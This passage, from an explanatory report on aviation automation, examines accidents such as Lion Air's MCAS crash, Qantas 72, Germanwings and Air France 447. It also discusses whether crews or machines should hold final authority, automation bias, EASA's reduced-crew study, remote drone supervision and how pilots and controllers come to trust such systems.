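2. The captain pulled back on the control column and used an electric switch to move the stabiliser back.
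3. His use of the switch also reset MCAS, so it could start again five seconds later.

A pilot who corrects too little each time gradually loses control. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 1.5. After three rounds it is 3 degrees out of position. The captain made large enough corrections to hold altitude, but he handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer corrected too little, and everyone on board died. The force on the column had reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms), while US rules allow for 75 pounds, and only briefly.

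The aircraft did have an override, a pair of cut-out switches that stop the electric motor from moving the stabiliser. Another crew had used them when the same fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, after a third pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. When the captain turned the motor back on, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off again and flew to Jakarta. He didn't mention the switches or the unwanted nose-down movement in his written report, so the next crew had no warning.

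Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. Both crews started pulling back that quickly, but the first needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and the second never identified it. KNKT found that the manuals and training did not cover MCAS. Boeing's simulator tests had also left out the faulty sensor and the many alarms it would set off. Its test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that crews would fully correct each one.

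A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, according to a Reuters report in Malaysiakini. AVweb's *Lion Air* says that investigators cited MCAS as a factor in both accidents, and that MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Code7700 explains that on many older aircraft, a system that pushes the nose down acts only when two sensors agree. If the sensors differ, it only alerts the pilots.

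### Qantas 72: false data despite three units

More sensors make such errors rarer but do not eliminate them. The Airbus A330 has three units that supply its flight control computers with data such as speed and angle of attack. On 7 October 2008, one of these units began sending brief false values during Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth. Two minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011).

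FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. A weaker one followed nearly three minutes later. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia about an hour after declaring an emergency.

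The computers could normally filter out bad values, but they could not handle several false angle-of-attack readings sent by one unit 1.2 seconds apart. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post quoting the investigators, says this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus has since redesigned the calculation. An override could not have prevented the first injuries, because no pilot could have understood and cancelled the command in under two seconds.

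### Germanwings 9525: a pilot who intended to crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend to the ground. He had practised the settings on the previous flight, according to the BEA, the French accident investigator. He kept the door locked until the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

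On Germanwings Flight 9525, the autopilot worked correctly and carried out the co-pilot's settings. The first knocks on the cockpit door came about five and a half minutes before the impact, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016). The ground proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but it could only warn the co-pilot, who was causing the crash. An automatic system with authority to climb might have saved the aircraft if he had been unable to switch it off.

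The cockpit door posed a similar problem, because it was strong enough to stop hijackers and so also kept out people trying to save the aircraft. BEA proposed no change to the locking rules, arguing that no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). Similarly, if pilots can cancel an automatic recovery that was triggered by mistake, a murderous pilot can also cancel one that is needed. Designers could require two people to agree before cancelling a recovery, but that would fail if one pilot was unconscious or locked out.

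### Auto GCAS takes control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter can take control from a pilot. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control.

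In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor repeatedly called on him to recover as the jet fell from over 3 miles up to below 4,400 feet. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than four seconds before impact.

The system has to meet three requirements, in this order:

1. *Do no harm.* It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
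2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's requirements, even though it is the system's purpose. Pilots may fly low over hills many times for each time they are about to hit one, so a system that climbed too early would repeatedly disrupt normal flying. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. MCAS would have failed the requirement to do no harm, because one bad sensor could make it keep lowering the nose.

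In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Even if the tests matched normal service, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 560 recoveries (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The recovery count also doesn't show how often the system would activate needlessly. Air Force Reserve Command says testers are still working on fixes for problems found in service.

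*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) calls the student's recovery the fourth confirmed save since the system entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. More than 600 F-16s had it by then. The Air Force predicted that it would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The Air Force later began using the system on the F-35, and the fighter's program office expected it to prevent more than 26 collisions with the ground, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

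### The argument for human final authority

The argument for letting the crew override any automatic system rests on four premises:

- *Every automatic system will sometimes be wrong.* The 737 MAX and Qantas 72 strongly support this. Engineers had given the A330 three data units and a way to reject bad values, and they still missed a rare pattern.
- *The crew will recognise the error in time.* This is much weaker. The first Lion Air crew managed it, but the second didn't, and the Qantas crew had no chance to stop the first dive.
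- *The crew can then do something better.* The first Lion Air crew could, because they were able to try the switches and watch what happened. The Tupolev's crew had less information than TCAS, and the controller had even told them to look for the Boeing on the wrong side.
- *The crew wants to land safely.* This is almost always true, but it was false on the Germanwings flight.

The argument for letting the crew prevail is strongest when they have minutes to investigate and can see something that the machine can't. It doesn't justify ignoring a resolution advisory merely because a controller gave a different instruction.

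### The argument for machine final authority

The opposite argument also has four premises:

- *People sometimes fail when a machine would not.* The unconscious F-16 pilot is the clearest example. The Tupolev's crew and the Germanwings co-pilot failed in quite different ways.
- *The machine can detect that it needs to act.* Auto GCAS doesn't have to work out whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or suicidal, since it only calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. MCAS had a similarly simple test but relied on a single sensor.
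- *Its action will be better than the pilot's.* Just before a crash, almost any climb is better than continuing. A minute earlier, the pilot may already have a good plan to turn away.
- *It will prevent more harm than it causes.* This depends on how often the system is needed and how often it activates by mistake.

The last premise can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance per flight that the system is needed, s the chance that it then prevents a fatal crash, q the chance per flight of a false activation, and h the chance that a false activation causes a fatal crash. If each crash kills about the same number of people, the system saves more lives than it costs when

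p × s > q × h

Suppose an airliner needs such a system once in 10 million flights, the system works 90% of the time, and one false activation in 20 causes a crash. The system then prevents more crashes than it causes only if false activations are rarer than about one in 556,000 flights. For a fighter that needs it once in 100,000 flights, with the other figures unchanged, the limit is about one in 5,600. The same equipment could therefore make a fighter safer and an airliner more dangerous.

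Fighters have a particular need for automatic ground collision avoidance. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, has published a case for wider use of the technology. It says engineers see no reason why airliners could not have it, but asks whether the system might interfere with normal airline flying and notes that pilots insist on final authority.

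Saving more lives overall may also not be enough to justify letting the machine prevail over the crew. The people who die in a false activation would otherwise have landed safely, so they bear a risk that benefits passengers on other flights.

### When has machine authority worked?

Auto GCAS has the best record of the systems that take control themselves. TCAS leaves the flying to the crew, but the rules now expect them to comply. Together with the failures, they suggest five conditions for giving a machine priority over a crew:

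- *The task is narrow.* Avoiding the ground or one nearby aircraft is a much clearer goal than making a flight go well.
- *A person has too little time to act.* The machine shouldn't take over while the crew can still solve the problem.
- *The sensing is reliable.* One faulty sensor must not be enough to trigger a dangerous action, and the system should stop acting when its sensors disagree.
- *False activation is rare.* It also has to be mild enough to survive, especially if it does its damage before anyone can respond.
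- *The crew has an override.* They need to know about it and be able to use it under stress. A switch is of little use if nobody has told the pilots about the function it disables.

The Germanwings crash is a good argument against letting pilots override the machine, but the flight before the Lion Air crash shows the danger of not letting them. Without the cut-out switches, that crew would have had to keep countering MCAS all the way to Jakarta. Until designers can rule out faults like these, an override is the safer choice, though it leaves passengers with no protection from a suicidal pilot.

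Choosing an airport and keeping aircraft apart in normal traffic meet few of these conditions:

| Condition | Diversion with a capable crew | Routine separation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | No, it involves fuel, weather, medical care and more | Partly, since the minimum distance is clear but controllers also plan and coordinate |
| Too little time for a person | Rarely | No, there are usually several minutes |
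| Reliable sensing | Partly, because data on traffic or closures may be missing | Partly, because radar shows positions but not what pilots will do |
| Rare false activation | Hard to define, since several airports may be acceptable | Doubtful, since controllers report many false alarms |
| Override | Yes, the crew can choose another airport | Yes, if a controller is still following the traffic |

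A machine should advise a capable crew about a diversion and leave the decision to them. This changes if the only pilot collapses, the emergency Garmin designed Autoland for. The King Air pilots near Denver could have cancelled the automatic landing, so they kept final authority.

Total engine failure at low altitude, as on US Airways flight 1549, is an intermediate case. A machine might decide sooner than the crew, but if an error in estimating the aircraft's height or remaining thrust led it to turn back on its own, the crew would have little time to undo the turn.

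Controllers have several minutes to keep aircraft apart in routine traffic, so lack of time can't justify giving a machine authority. Letting a system give binding instructions that early would require proof that it controls traffic better than people do, and the Project Bluebird agents have not yet met the safety standard for trainee controllers. The system would also add a third source of instructions, alongside the controller and TCAS, so regulators would have to decide in advance which one crews should follow if the three disagree.

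## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's errors?

Most proposals for AI in aviation keep a person in charge, such as a pilot who can reject a suggested airport or a flow manager who can refuse a new route. This makes flights safer only if the person notices the machine's mistakes and has time to correct them. Suppose a system recommends an unsuitable airport once in 1,000 diversions. If pilots catch nine out of ten bad recommendations, one gets through in every 10,000 diversions. But in Zhang's experiment, six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations accepted a bad one. At that rate, the supervisor would add very little, because a bad recommendation would get through about once in 1,300 diversions.

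### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervision is harder than it looks. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which is often the hardest part, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge saw three problems with this:

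- *Watching.* Even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.
- *Checking.* If the machine decides faster than a person could, or uses more data, the person can't verify each decision. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.
- *Taking over.* Skills fade without practice. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.

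Better automation makes the loss of practice worse, because pilots take over far less often from an autopilot that fails every ten years than from one that fails every month. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

Learned systems make checking harder still, because the operator has no written rule to compare their answers with.

### Experiments on automation bias

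Bainbridge's paper was an argument, and later researchers measured the effects. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

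Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine fire message. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Some later remembered seeing signs of fire that had never appeared.

*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, found that automation bias persisted in two-pilot crews. Training about the bias and on-screen reminders to verify information had no measurable effect.

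Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found the same pattern among air traffic controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*. A reliable aid helped controllers detect conflicts, but when it missed one, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid.

### Which skills fade?

Professionals often say they fear losing their skills, and the evidence partly supports them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental skills that a supervisor needs most and that automation normally replaces, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

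Surprise also makes the task harder. In another 747 simulator study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had practised in training. The pilots responded well when an emergency unfolded as it had in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. A test that announces the failure in advance will therefore overstate how well supervisors respond to unexpected failures.

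### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

The flight computers detected that the speed readings disagreed and rejected them. They disconnected the autopilot and the automatic engine control, and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). The crew then had to fly with the same faulty readings that the computers had rejected.

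The co-pilots heard an alarm and saw that the autopilot was off, but they got no direct message that the airspeed readings disagreed. They needed only to hold a normal nose angle and engine power until the readings became reliable again, which took about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
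|---|---|
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and lasts 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

The stall warning also misled the crew. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning sounded again.

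In its final report (2012), the BEA found that the crew never identified the stall. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. The captain had barely begun his rest, but he came back too late to work out what was happening. The accident shows all three of Bainbridge's problems, although better training alone would not have been a complete remedy because the warning was confusing.

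### The European study of reduced crews

Some manufacturers want one pilot to supervise the aircraft alone for part of the flight. On commercial flights, EASA's rules currently require two pilots at the controls of all jets and of any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The agency commissioned a study from a group led by the Dutch centre NLR, which published its main findings in June 2025. The study covered two concepts:

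- In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Both are at the controls for take-off and landing.
- In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot flies the whole way.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, went through about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and compared a lone pilot in cruise with a normal crew. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments:

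| | A320 simulator | A350 simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 5 | 9 |
| Pilot flying alone | The captain | Usually a first officer |
| Resting pilot | Could sleep in the cockpit | Waited outside the simulator |
| Emergencies | Engine fire | Sick passenger, double hydraulic failure |
| Main interest | Fatigue and waking up | Workload and decisions |

#### Fatigue

Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*). Several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. But the pilots had arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average, and they weren't allowed coffee during the flight. The experiment shows that a lone pilot can become dangerously tired under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in service.

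Lone pilots also can't leave their seats. The experiments used two-and-a-half-hour shifts, and healthy pilots on average need the toilet slightly more than once in that time.

#### Sleep inertia

Sleep inertia is the grogginess that impairs thinking just after waking. Research cited in the final report suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. In the A320 experiment, three crews had an engine fire about four minutes after the resting pilot woke up. Two other crews had the fire about an hour after the pilot woke up.

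The crews with a newly woken pilot pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the others, and both groups released the second extinguisher after about two minutes. Sleep inertia had no visible effect on these urgent steps. However, one of the three newly woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs. Pilots also practise engine fires often and follow a checklist for them, whereas choosing an airport requires more judgement. Five crews are too few to rule out even a large effect.

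The obvious precaution is to keep the woken pilot out of decisions for a while. In the A350 experiment, resting pilots were supposed to wait 15 minutes before helping. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) report in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* that five of the nine broke this rule in the sick passenger scenario and six did in the hydraulic failure. Most of them were captains, who were legally responsible for the flight and were watching a colleague struggle. They had not slept, but a procedure that depends on a captain doing nothing in an emergency is unlikely to work.

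#### Cross-checking

Two pilots can catch each other's slips. During the hydraulic failure, a lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. During the medical emergency, another chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport was closed. He found the mistake when he explained his decision to the captain, who had returned to the cockpit.

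The lone pilot also has to decide when to ask for help. As the passenger's condition changed, four of the nine pilots called the captain back early, while five waited until a doctor reported a heart attack and asked for an immediate diversion. Several said they would hesitate to wake a senior colleague without a good reason. Three pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10 during the hydraulic failure, even though the autopilot was still working.

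Every crew began both scenarios with one pilot alone, so the experiment had no normal two-pilot group for comparison. It shows how a lone pilot can make mistakes, but not how much more often than two pilots would.

#### Incapacitation

The simulator tests did not include pilots who became ill, so the study's evidence on incapacitation comes from the survey and earlier research. In one earlier experiment, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect the same range of problems as a second pilot. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, for instance, but a colleague can also notice odd behaviour and ask a question.

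Complete pilot incapacitation is very rare. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite a rate of up to 0.45 medical cases per 10 million flight hours. In their survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey didn't define the term and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. They still suggest that a monitor built only to detect a collapsed pilot would miss most cases of incapacitation.

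In US accident data from the 1980s, a pilot became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all with a single pilot aboard.

A loss of cabin pressure could incapacitate both pilots. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

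### What the study concluded

EASA concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between one pilot in cruise and today's two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. This is weaker than a finding that reduced crews are unsafe. Manufacturers were developing systems to support a lone pilot but had not given the researchers details, so the researchers could not assess whether those systems would work.

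Pilots' associations drew stronger conclusions from the result. ALPA (2025), a North American pilots' union, said that EASA had validated its warning that removing a pilot "undermines aviation safety". IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told ICAO's Assembly that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but can't replace a missing pilot. That is a prediction about future technology, which the study did not test. The European Cockpit Association called the push for smaller crews "commercially driven", according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

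The associations have a direct interest in pilots' jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling new cockpits. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit from having only one pilot on duty during cruise unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

Airbus said it was studying the use of one pilot during cruise, but not whole flights with a single pilot, according to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). An industry source said the A350 used for these flights would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that would keep working in more situations. Travel Tomorrow quotes Airbus as saying that crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit". Airbus's case depends on equipment that the NLR group could not examine.

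EASA has since turned to what it calls a "Smart Cockpit", with tools that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. It wants manufacturers to prove these tools' benefit on normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews again. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly to stay in research for some years.

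The study also did not test an AI second pilot. Such a system might have detected that Lisbon was closed and would not get tired. Several pilots in the A350 experiment asked for software to recommend an airport as a second opinion. But Zhang's pilots, who were also alone, often accepted a bad recommendation. To replace a colleague's cross-check, the software would have to challenge the pilot's choice, and the pilot would have to be able to tell when the software was wrong. An experiment would need to compare a lone pilot using such software with a normal crew, and include cases where the software fails.

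### Supervising several aircraft from the ground

A remote supervisor has the same duties as a pilot in the cockpit but can't feel vibration or hear an engine stop. A command sent through a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator also takes about a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the response takes just as long to return, not counting any delay in the equipment.

In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one and then two simulated drones on military missions. Two forms of automation, an autopilot and spoken alerts, each lowered the pilots' workload and improved their performance.

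Companies would save most if one person could supervise many aircraft. Researchers estimate the maximum number, N, from the time an aircraft can fly without attention (neglect time, NT) and the time the supervisor spends on it when it needs attention (interaction time, IT):

N = NT / IT + 1

If each aircraft can fly alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person could supervise 10. But this assumes that the supervisor switches instantly from one aircraft to another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT), which includes the time an aircraft waits because the supervisor is busy or hasn't noticed that it needs help:

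N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 6 minutes of waiting, the number in this example falls from 10 to 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's own data, including waiting time lowered the estimate by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. The estimate fell by 36% even when highly automated aircraft needed a person only for exceptions.

The formula also describes average demand, so it is a poor guide to emergencies. In a storm, all four aircraft could need new routes at once. If each decision takes 3 minutes, the last aircraft waits 9 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. A company could reduce this risk by keeping spare supervisors or assigning each supervisor aircraft in different regions.

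### When the data link fails

If the control link fails, the supervisor can't override anything. Operators program a lost-link procedure in advance, such as climbing to a set height, circling and then flying home. In the United States, the aircraft also switches its transponder to code 7400 so that controllers know nobody is steering it. Controllers can clear other traffic out of the way if they know which route it will follow.

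These procedures can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base as planned, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

A lost-link procedure also depends on the rest of the aircraft working. In April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the US border in Arizona when the pilot's console froze. The pilot transferred control to a second console, where a lever was in the position that cuts off fuel, and the engine stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had not followed the checklist for matching the controls.

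The pilot saw the drone losing height but didn't know why. The crew then cut the link so that the drone would start its lost-link procedure, which included a climb to 15,000 feet. Without engine power it could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales without injuring anyone. The supervisor had caused the fault, failed to diagnose it and handed the aircraft back to automation that was not designed to handle it. A company that wants to rely on remote supervision therefore also has to show what the aircraft will do when the link and another essential system fail together.

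## Do pilots, controllers and passengers trust such systems, and should they?

Pilots and controllers need calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. A supervisor who rejects every recommendation is as little use as one who accepts them all. John Lee and Katrina See set out the idea of calibrated trust in a 2004 article, *Trust in Automation*.

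### How researchers measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. People rate how much they trust a system, often on a scale from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. Researchers can also watch what people do, such as how often they accept the system's advice, how quickly they respond and how long they leave the automation on.

Questionnaires and observed behaviour can both mislead as measures of trust. People don't always act on the opinions they give in a questionnaire, and they may act for reasons other than trust. Airline crews, for instance, have to follow a TCAS resolution advisory whether or not they trust the system.

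Counting how often people accept advice has a less obvious flaw. Suppose three pilots each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad:

| Pilot | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| B | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| C | 72 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 72% |

Pilot A accepts nine out of ten recommendations whether they are good or bad, and so might as well reject them at random. Pilot C wastes 18 good recommendations but stops every bad one. An airline that looked only at overall acceptance would rate A as highly as B, and above C. A more useful measure is

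gap = share of good advice accepted − share of bad advice accepted

which is 0 for A, 100 percentage points for B and 80 for C. Researchers can calculate it only if they include some bad advice, as Zhang and colleagues did when their aid recommended the crowded airport at Hanover.

### What 231 aviation professionals told EASA

In an EASA (2025) survey that closed in January 2024, eight imagined uses of AI received an average rating of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance combined. Comfort scored highest, at 4.58, and trust lowest, at 4.28.

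| What the AI does in the scenario | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assigns airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| Controls traffic alongside a human planner | 4.71 |
| Assigns airline crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 |
| Starts a go-around by itself | 4.46 |
| Recognises speech, better for some voices than others | 4.43 |
| Inspects aircraft structures | 4.36 |
| Monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of overload | 4.18 |
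| Separates aircraft for years, then fails | 3.62 |

#### The automatic go-around

In the go-around scenario, the AI has learned from earlier flights to recognise landings that are likely to go wrong. When the risk is about to pass a threshold, the AI sounds a warning and starts the go-around itself, although the pilot can override it. Half of those who answered would accept this, 34% would not, and 16% had no opinion.

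More of them, 59%, at least somewhat trusted the system to be as safe as pilots flying manually. So some people seem to consider the system safe enough but still don't want it to act first. The gap is approximate because slightly fewer people answered the question about acceptance.

Those who rejected the system mostly wanted human oversight or worried about who would be accountable. One respondent predicted many more go-arounds, because a pilot may sensibly continue a landing when one value is slightly over its limit. Even a low error rate could easily cause this. If 3 landings in 1,000 need a go-around and the system also triggers by mistake in 1% of the others, it would start about ten needless go-arounds for every three necessary ones. EASA gave respondents no error rates, so they had no reliability figure on which to base their trust.

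#### The controller who is out of practice

The lowest-scoring scenario is set in 2035, when an AI system separates aircraft over several countries and a controller has to step in only about once a year, for something minor. The controller practises in a simulator every three months. Then a cyberattack disables the system during heavy traffic, and the controller has to take over.

About their skills for this situation, 32% of respondents felt comfortable and 53% did not. When asked whether they were ready to work without the AI, 49% did not agree that they were. Many asked for regular manual practice, and some thought no amount of occasional training could replace it. This fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skills.

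But these questions measured people's trust in themselves, not in AI. The scenario in which an AI controls traffic alongside a human planner scored more than a point higher, even though it involves much the same technology, which also resolves conflicts automatically and talks to pilots. The main difference is that one story ends with a collapse and the other describes a working team, so the same people can sound confident or worried depending on which one they read.

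#### Who should answer for a loss of separation?

EASA continued the story about the human planner. The digital controller fails and two aircraft lose separation, without further consequences. Respondents chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable:

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the system | 22.9% | 13.0% |
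| Authority that approved or oversees it | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the system | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |

The questions didn't define the two words, so respondents may have understood them differently. Berlenga concludes that responsibility falls first on the organisation that uses the system. But the designer and the manufacturer together received 37.7% of the votes for responsibility, slightly more than the provider, and might have come first if EASA had offered "the company that made it" as a single choice. Very few respondents blamed the human planner, and 227 of the 231 wanted regulation to settle accountability.

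#### Limits of the survey

EASA recruited survey respondents through its own AI community and online, and required them to have a link to AI. About three-quarters worked directly with AI systems. Volunteers for such a survey probably know more about AI than most crews, or feel more strongly about it. Berlenga's profile of the respondents doesn't give the number of pilots or controllers, and some respondents must have been imagining a job they had never done.

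The averages also combine different kinds of trust. In the go-around scenario, EASA asked whether people trusted the system to be safe. In the scenario with the monitored pilot, it asked whether people trusted that their data would stay private.

The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga states. The overall score of 4.4 is therefore only slightly above neutral, and the score for the out-of-practice controller is below neutral instead of roughly in the middle.

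EASA also says that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the figure was 171 of 231, or 74%. This doesn't show strong opposition to AI. If each respondent independently had a one-in-six chance of rejecting each of the eight scenarios, about 77% would reject at least one.

### How F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

Researchers can learn more from people who use a real system. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, describes a US Air Force study of Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 just before it would hit the ground. Researchers surveyed and interviewed pilots in each of three years between 2015 and 2018:

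| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Level of trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | Highly variable, and moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | Very high | About 34% |

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, reports that pilots fiercely resisted the system during its development. In the first year of the study, many pilots knew little about how it worked. It had made errors early on, and some units flew with it switched off.

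Lyons gives several reasons why trust grew:

- *The system saved pilots.* The turning point was the recovery of the unconscious student, because the Air Force had it on video.
- *Pilots could predict it.* Symbols called chevrons appear on the pilot's display as a recovery approaches, and pilots learned to read them.
- *They tried the manoeuvre themselves.* Instructors had pilots use a related function that performs a recovery when the pilot asks for it.
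- *Engineers improved it.* They used what pilots told the researchers, and by the third year they had a fix on the way for needless activations.

Pilots at first trusted Auto GCAS less than its flight tests justified, since it had completed them without a failed recovery years before the first survey. They had some reason for caution, because tests can't reveal every problem that appears in service. The video probably influenced pilots more than a single recovery should have. It showed that the system could work when a pilot needed it, but not how often it would activate unnecessarily. Pilots seem to have judged these separately, because in the second year they worried more about needless activations even as their overall trust rose.

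The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half over the three years. Lyons doesn't say whether the same people answered each time, so some of the rise could come from a change in who took part.

Fighter pilots may also be able to distrust one machine without distrusting others like it. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation with several drones, one of them unreliable, in which the pilots' distrust of that drone did not spread to the rest. Calibrated trust would look like this, but Lyons, who also worked on this study, told PsyPost that other researchers still need to repeat it.

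### Controllers who know their tools' weak spots

The UK controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield observed had learned where their software worked well and where it had caused them unexpected trouble, and their trust in it varied with the situation. The researchers call these patterns "contours" of trust, like the lines that show height on a map.

Controllers learn much of this from one another. They work in teams called watches, which share tips about the tools and develop their own ways of using them. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Controllers can't learn this about a tool they have never tried. That is one reason to take seriously the complaint by the US controllers' union that it had no part in testing SMART.

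This is the best description of calibrated trust among working controllers, but it relies on the controllers' own accounts. Procter and Rouncefield did not check these against a record of the tools' errors, so a controller who calls a tool 90% right could be mistaken.

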